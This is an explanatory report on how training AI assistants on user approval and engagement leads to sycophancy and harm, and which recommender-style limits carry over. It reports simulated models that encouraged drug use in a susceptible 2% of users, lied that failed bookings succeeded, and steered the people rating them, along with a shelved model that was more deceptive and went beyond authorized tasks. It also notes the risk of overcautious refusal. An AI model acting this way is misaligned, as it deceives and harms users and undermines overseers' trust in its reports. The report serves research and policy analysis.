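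OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and people who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that people in the test were also more likely to return daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and it released the update because the user data was positive.

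The live test was not an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on users' immediate approval. If users rate flattery highly, training produces more of it, and the test then counts the increase as an improvement.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the assistant's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback did not remove the whole problem. It restored a version from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, were too sycophantic.

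OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a release. It committed to blocking releases on testers' judgement even when live metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

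The episode is good evidence that user approval in a live test can lead a company to release a worse assistant. The evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused the sycophancy is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post describes a version trained with the other changes but without the new reward, a comparison that would have isolated the reward's effect.

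### Harm aimed at a few users, in simulation

A live test measures average approval, which can hide what happens to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta, on conversations that the users rated highly or poorly.

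In one setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to act on those urges. The chatbot learned to use descriptions of the users' character to distinguish the two groups. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 70% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones approve of sound advice, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones approve of harmful encouragement. Training on user approval then favours giving sound advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to susceptible ones.

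| What the assistant does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

Training would quickly eliminate a policy of encouraging everyone, because it would badly hurt the company. The highest-scoring policy encourages only the susceptible users, and a live test would show it as a gain of 1.4 percentage points.

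In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could falsely reassure a company. The other remedy used a second language model to exclude harmful conversations from training. This often reduced the harm but did not always remove it. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

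Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the changes. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. The benchmarks did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The researchers decided which behaviour the simulated users would reward, so their results cannot show how common such users are or how often a commercial assistant learns to target them. The results do show that training can find and exploit a small group if its members reward harmful answers. This happened even when the description of a susceptible user did not say that the person was gullible. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. These are much smaller than today's leading assistants, and companies use more safeguards than the study did. The live tests at Chai and Meta did not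 compare susceptible users with others, so they cannot show how often this targeting happens either.

### What people approve of in real conversations

Evidence that real users sometimes reward harmful answers comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used automated classifiers on 1.5 million Claude conversations to look for three risks:

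- The user may come to believe something false.
- The user may let Claude make moral judgements for them.
- The user may let Claude take or script personal decisions that do not fit the user's values.

Severe cases of the first risk were the most common, but they occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them.

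The team also examined more than 500,000 user-rated interactions. Interactions with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This does not prove that people liked the risky part of the answer, since each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply.

Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways that conflicted with their values, often because they said they regretted it. A company can use feedback to detect harm that users notice, but high ratings may also reward responses that harm users without their noticing.

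An assistant does not necessarily pick up a tendency in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite these problems, then had the reward model choose from increasingly large sets of answers. Choosing from more answers did not greatly change the share of problematic ones. This suggests that the reward model did not strongly encourage the problem but would not have corrected it either.

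Moderate and severe cases became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who rate answers may have changed.

### Flattery, decisions and reliance

Sycophantic advice does not always lead people to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI model. The model gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, these discussions brought the final choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were among people who had no AI advice.

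The likely reason is that the advice still contained useful facts and some counterarguments. When the researchers told the model to be more sycophantic, choices converged less but did not move further apart than they did without AI.

Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. In a comparison of 102 other models from 17 companies, Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards more sycophancy. These findings are good evidence against the idea that users always want more flattery and that companies will keep supplying it. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this, since many users complained within days, though people in the live test had liked the update.

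However, the model comparison covered only first replies, and sycophancy may grow over a long conversation. The experiment also concerned short decisions that researchers had chosen, not a person's relationships or delusions. And if 2% of participants were unusually susceptible, they would have numbered only about 30, too few to affect the average much.

Effects on relationships may take longer to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one that lasted three weeks, people who used a sycophantic assistant became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. The researchers suggest that an assistant offering effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge each other.

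Emotional reliance is harder to link to training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

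### Engagement goals after the rollback

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

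In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. The article says these signals include one-click feedback, and that relying on them had significantly increased daily use. GPT-4o learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day, according to a passage of the article quoted in ziyunli's notes. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little in science or reasoning.

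A company that selects assistants by how many people return can truthfully say it does not maximize time spent. One reward model at Chai, which predicted whether users would accept a reply, raised retention by a quarter but barely lengthened conversations. Daily active users are also a poor measure of whether engagement is healthy. Sharma and colleagues found people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and said they could not make decisions alone. Such a person counts as one daily active user, as does someone who opens the assistant each morning to check a spreadsheet.

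## Which limits carry over from recommenders to AI assistants

Usage figures do not distinguish dependence from healthy use, so a company that wants to protect dependent users needs a separate limit, just as a recommender needs one for harmful videos that keep people watching. Some recommender limits work for assistants with few changes, but others rely on features that a feed has and an assistant lacks, such as a stock of existing items.

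| Lesson from recommenders | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put a price on predicted harm and adjust it until harm meets a ceiling | Carries over | Training can subtract a cost from the reward in the same way |
| Block a launch that breaks a guardrail | Carries over | A company can test a finished model before releasing it |
| Retune the weights automatically after each update | Carries over in part | A new weight usually means new training |
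| Bar harmful items with a filter | Carries over in part | There is no stock to screen in advance, and users can rephrase a blocked request |
| Rank goals in strict order | Carries over in part | The method suits yes-or-no rules but not degrees of risk |
| Space out a theme | Does not carry over | The user chooses the subject |
| Limit time | Carries over in part | Minutes are easy to count but treat homework and dependence alike |
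| Track exposure over weeks | Carries over in part | It requires a record of private conversations |
| Trust what users state over what they do | Carries over in part | Users may approve of flattery, and the assistant can influence their answers |
| Check limits from outside | Carries over in part | Test accounts work, but outsiders rarely see real conversations |

### A learned price on harmful answers

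Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the learned penalty to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a model on a reward model's scores. Their version has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compare answers to the same prompt, ranking them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
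2. A reward model R learns to predict helpfulness. A cost model C learns to predict harm, with scores above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones.
3. Training maximizes the average of R subject to the average of C being at most −d. A larger d makes the limit stricter.
4. A multiplier λ sets the price of cost in units of reward. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is under it.

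Ranking helpfulness and safety separately makes the raters' task easier. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer may be more helpful than a refusal, but the refusal is safer, and a rater who gives one overall ranking has to decide how to weigh the two. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on overall rankings.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new weaknesses. On test prompts chosen largely to provoke harm, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also judged the final model more helpful than the original.

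Safe RLHF compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. Very low values made the model less safe, and very high values made it less helpful. Even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than the learned multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. By Lagrangian duality, the right fixed value should produce about the same model as the learned multiplier if training reaches the optimum. The comparison therefore mainly shows how hard it is to find that value by trial and error when each trial requires a training run.

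The researchers originally wanted every answer to be harmless, but they limited the average harm score instead because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee more. This limit is weak because harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90 answers score −2 and ten score +5, the average is −1.3, so the model meets a ceiling of zero even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. The experiments also covered only single exchanges.

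Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to prompts with images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

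*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several constraints at once and studies whether the final model in a training run converges. A recommender can let the penalty weight on a limit fluctuate around the right value, because the feed then meets the limit on average over many visits. But a company releases one version of an assistant, and if training stops while the weight is still fluctuating, that version could break the limit.

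A constraint can also set a minimum level of helpfulness while training maximizes safety, as in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026). Training reduced the model's shortfall from that minimum from 0.2394 points to 0.0006 and also raised its safety score. This kind of limit would prevent an assistant from becoming safe by refusing everything. However, the scores come from learned reward models, not from people.

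### A ceiling on the reward

A reward model is reliable only up to a certain score, beyond which further gains make answers worse. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this score the "proxy point". The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Training on either reward alone first improved the overall quality of the replies and then reduced it.

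The best stopping point for one reward also depended on the level of the other, because the two were correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore set a target for each reward at its proxy point and let the multipliers adjust so that training reached the targets without exceeding them. Companies seldom limit a feed this way. The equivalent would be to cap predicted engagement itself, on the theory that very high predictions are more likely to reflect clickbait than value.

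Such a cap could help in cases like Meta's experiment with heart reactions, where training to increase predicted hearts made Meta AI say goodbye far too often. Meta could have measured the level of predicted hearts at which goodbyes started to increase, then trained the model to aim for that level and no higher. Finding the level requires a measure of quality that does not depend on hearts. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of automatic text measures instead of human ratings, so their experiment does not show that people would prefer the results.

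*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt the method with a language model as the reward model. Its researchers trained several times without a limit, noted where quality peaked in each run, and used the most conservative peak as the target. They also changed how the method bounds its multipliers, because the original left them high too long after the model met its constraints.

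There is little public evidence that companies use learned multipliers in deployed assistants. The closest production method is "safe completions", which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes it as teaching the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, for example by giving a general answer instead of dangerous detail. This description matches constrained optimization, but a company could pursue the same goal with fixed weights rather than learned multipliers.

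### Filtering answers that do not exist yet

A platform can check a video once and apply the result to a million views. An assistant writes each answer for one person, so a classifier has to check the answer as it is written or just before the user sees it. Human reviewers can only check a sample of answers afterwards.

Wrongly blocking something harmless also does more damage in an assistant than in a feed. A feed that wrongly bars a video shows the next one and the user notices nothing, whereas an assistant that wrongly blocks an answer gives the user a refusal. In the earlier example, recommending a harmful video was four times as bad as barring a harmless one, so the best threshold was 0.2. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much damage as wrongly barring a video, the best threshold rises to 0.5, and the filter lets through more answers that are harmful. Giving a partial answer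 does less damage than refusing, which makes a stricter filter easier to justify.

Users of an assistant can also reword a blocked request and try again, which users of a feed can't do with a barred video. If a classifier stops 95% of harmful answers and a user phrases the same request in 20 ways, at least one harmful answer gets through 64% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because they resemble each other, and the company can count them and respond to a series of blocked requests.

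Filters and training penalties need different signals. When Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's score as the cost in training, harmlessness improved much less than with their cost model, which was also trained on which of two harmful answers was worse. A classifier that only separates safe answers from unsafe ones provides little information about how to make a very harmful answer less harmful.

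### Tests that can stop a release

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block its release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

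This is strong evidence that a guardrail can hold against commercial pressure, at least when a failure is serious. Outsiders still can't tell where OpenAI sets the limit. OpenAI chooses both the tests and the passing scores, just as YouTube chooses ε.

A failed guardrail is also harder to repair in an assistant than in a recommender. YouTube's ACT can raise a weight overnight, but no single setting makes a deceptive model honest, so the company may have to retrain it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes a method more like ACT. It leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes. A company could adjust the balance without retraining, but only for harms its cost model detects.

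Companies deliberately use hard cases in release tests for rare harms, because a random sample of ordinary use can easily miss them. If a model fails badly in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results for an update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each of three areas. The table converts the reported pass rates into failure rates and compares them with the company's estimates for real use.

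| Area | Users showing possible signs in a week | Failures on hard cases, before and after | Fall on hard cases | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50%, 3% | 94% | 80% |

Results on the hard cases correctly predicted the direction of the change each time, but overstated the improvement in two of the three areas. A failure here is an answer that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own definition of good behaviour. Clinicians who rated answers for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a 97% pass rate on reliance does not mean that clinicians would approve of 97% of the answers.

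OpenAI said in the same post that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. This partly corrects the weakness that let the GPT-4o update through, because poor results on a reliance test can count against a model even when users love it.

### Putting human control first

Strict priority works badly in a feed because predicted minutes almost never tie. An assistant that carries out tasks faces some rules that it either follows or breaks, such as not using an account without permission. If several plans break no rule, the assistant can choose the most useful one.

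Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in the education-technology magazine THE Journal. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an assistant that could finish a report only by borrowing a colleague's password would have to leave it unfinished.

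Giving rules strict priority over usefulness is less clear-cut when it is uncertain whether an action breaks a rule. If one plan has a 0.1% chance of overstepping the assistant's permission and another has a 0.2% chance, strict priority always selects the first, even if it is far less useful. An assistant that applied strict priority literally might ask for approval at every step. A developer could avoid this by ignoring risks below a threshold, but would have to choose that threshold, as with a filter.

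Training raises a further difficulty because it uses numbers, not rankings. If finishing a task earns 10 points and breaking a rule loses 500, a plan with a 1% chance of breaking the rule has an expected penalty of 5, so training will favour it over doing nothing. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to rule out a 1% risk and 10,000 to rule out a 0.1% risk, and small errors in the estimated risk would then dominate the score. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether models can learn the ordering.

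### Long conversations and repeated visits

Dispersion does not carry over to AI assistants. TikTok can leave out the third sad video in a row because the user did not ask for it. With an assistant, the user chooses the theme, and someone who keeps returning to it may need a good answer more than anyone else, so the assistant can't respond to a third message about sadness by changing the subject.

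A company can limit how the assistant responds to a theme such as loneliness, for instance by requiring that at least one in any ten answers to a lonely user encourage contact with other people. This has the same form as a rule that every ten recommended items include an advertisement. OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when users show signs of reliance, though it has not announced a quota. A fixed quota could backfire if the encouragement came at the wrong moment or sounded scripted.

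To limit harm that builds up over weeks, a company first has to know whether the same people are affected each week. Platformer calculated from OpenAI's October 2025 rates that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed indications of suicidal planning. These groups overlap with the 1.2 million who showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of attachment every week, the problem would affect few people but persist. If a different 0.15% did each week, about 7.8% of users would show signs at some point in a year, mostly for a short time. The weekly rate would be the same in both cases, though they call for different remedies.

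OpenAI's message rates hint at intensity. It found signs of attachment in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of users. If these users sent as many messages as other people, about a fifth of their messages showed such signs, and the share was lower if they sent more. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can greatly alter the figures.

Some dangers are visible only across several conversations. A question about medicines may look harmless unless the assistant knows that the user talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specialized model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

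In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries cover acute danger but not emotional reliance, which is the closest parallel to a narrowing feed. A similar summary could record how many days in the past month a user showed signs of reliance, and the company could then track the worst-affected users separately, as conditional value at risk does for feeds.

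Such a record may conflict with privacy rules meant to protect the same people. A new California law requires that companion chatbots, by default, not remember earlier conversations with children. If the rule covers safety notes as well as ordinary memory, a chatbot would by default have no record that a child had talked about suicide the day before.

Time limits avoid this problem because a company can count minutes without analysing what anyone wrote. But time spent doesn't show how someone is using an assistant. A two-hour limit would stop a student who spends two hours on chemistry homework, but not one who spends 20 minutes asking whether a friend secretly hates them.

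### Who pays, and who gives the feedback

A platform that sells advertisements earns more when people spend more time on it. Under a flat subscription, extra use adds costs but no revenue. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company one cent, 300 answers cost $3 and 3,000 cost $30. The company would prefer subscribers who write little, and might welcome a limit on heavy use.

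A subscription weakens a company's incentive to maximize the minutes people spend with an assistant, but not its incentive to encourage dependence. The company would still want users to renew, and someone who feels unable to cope without the assistant is unlikely to cancel. Advertising to free users may bring back the incentive to maximize minutes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe.

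Assistants can also influence the feedback that trains them in ways that feeds can't. A recommender can change people's tastes by what it shows them, but it can't talk someone out of pressing "not interested". An assistant can reassure, flatter or mislead the person rating it. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant learned to mislead users by hiding an error. Moving from clicks to explicit feedback, which the European Commission recommends for TikTok, therefore protects users of an assistant less than users of a feed.

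Companies can ask people outside the conversation to estimate harm. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers written to someone else's prompt, so the model had no relationship with them to exploit. But they knew nothing about the person asking, and an answer that is fine for most people can be dangerous for someone in a delusional state. Companies could reduce this problem by showing raters the whole conversation, but only if the user agreed or the company removed identifying details.

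### What the law now covers

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This partly settles whether the Act covers AI assistants, but the decision does not extend to other companies' assistants. OpenAI must begin assessing and reducing systemic risks, including those to minors and to mental wellbeing, by January 2027.

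ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not cover the whole product. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagrees, emotional reliance could fall largely outside the assessment, because it develops in ordinary conversation.

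American states regulate conversations with companion chatbots more directly. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that all twelve laws require a way to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. Ten also protect minors, generally with measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependency. California and New York have since passed stricter rules.

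| Rule | Which assistants it covers | Main limits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | ChatGPT, at least its search function | Assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo yearly audits | January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Crisis protocol for everyone, break reminders every three hours for known minors | January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Companion chatbots open to children | Time limits, memory off by default, risk assessment before release, audits | Mostly July 2027 |
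| New York | Companion chatbots used by under-18s | Ban on 12 categories of unsafe feature | January 2027 |

The California Legislature's *SB 243* and Adam's Law share a definition of "companion chatbot" based on what a system can do, including meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, so the term covers more than apps that play a friend or partner. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that it probably includes some general-purpose assistants. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children.

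Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law will limit minors' time with chatbots and that OpenAI supported it. As of June, the bill proposed default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, bill analysis, *SB 1119*, 2026).

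The June version would also have required measures to prevent "excessively sycophantic" answers to children. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of optimizing engagement, and called it excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choice. This would have directly limited a behaviour that user feedback can encourage, but it set no numerical threshold, so an auditor would first have had to decide how much agreement is too much for a particular child.

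New York's law bans specific chatbot behaviour, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A court could order a company to pay damages, shut down a chatbot or destroy data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Older laws apply too. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

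Connecticut's law, in principle the strictest, prohibits offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company can reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Read literally, this is a hard constraint that almost no assistant could meet. While a platform can remove every known copy of a banned video, a model that composes its answers nearly always has some small chance of producing a harmful one. The law's effect therefore depends on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable".

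All these rules are hard to check because conversations with assistants are private, whereas anyone can watch a YouTube video and judge whether it breaks a rule. Under the DSA, approved researchers can ask OpenAI for data on systemic risks, but other researchers are entitled only to publicly accessible data, which excludes private chats. In the June version of the California bill, audit reports went to the attorney general and stayed confidential, with exceptions for law enforcement and for researchers who signed agreements.

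Researchers can find some harms with test accounts. They can repeat the same conversation with an assistant hundreds of times, posing as a 14-year-old in some runs and an adult in others, without waiting for a feed to adapt as they would with a recommender. To test for harm that depends on dialogue, they would need a person or another language model to play the user and react to each answer over days or weeks. To learn how often the harm occurs among real users, an auditor could run its own classifier on the company's servers and take away only the totals. Somebody would still have to check the classifier by reading a sample of conversations, ideally from users who had agreed to it.
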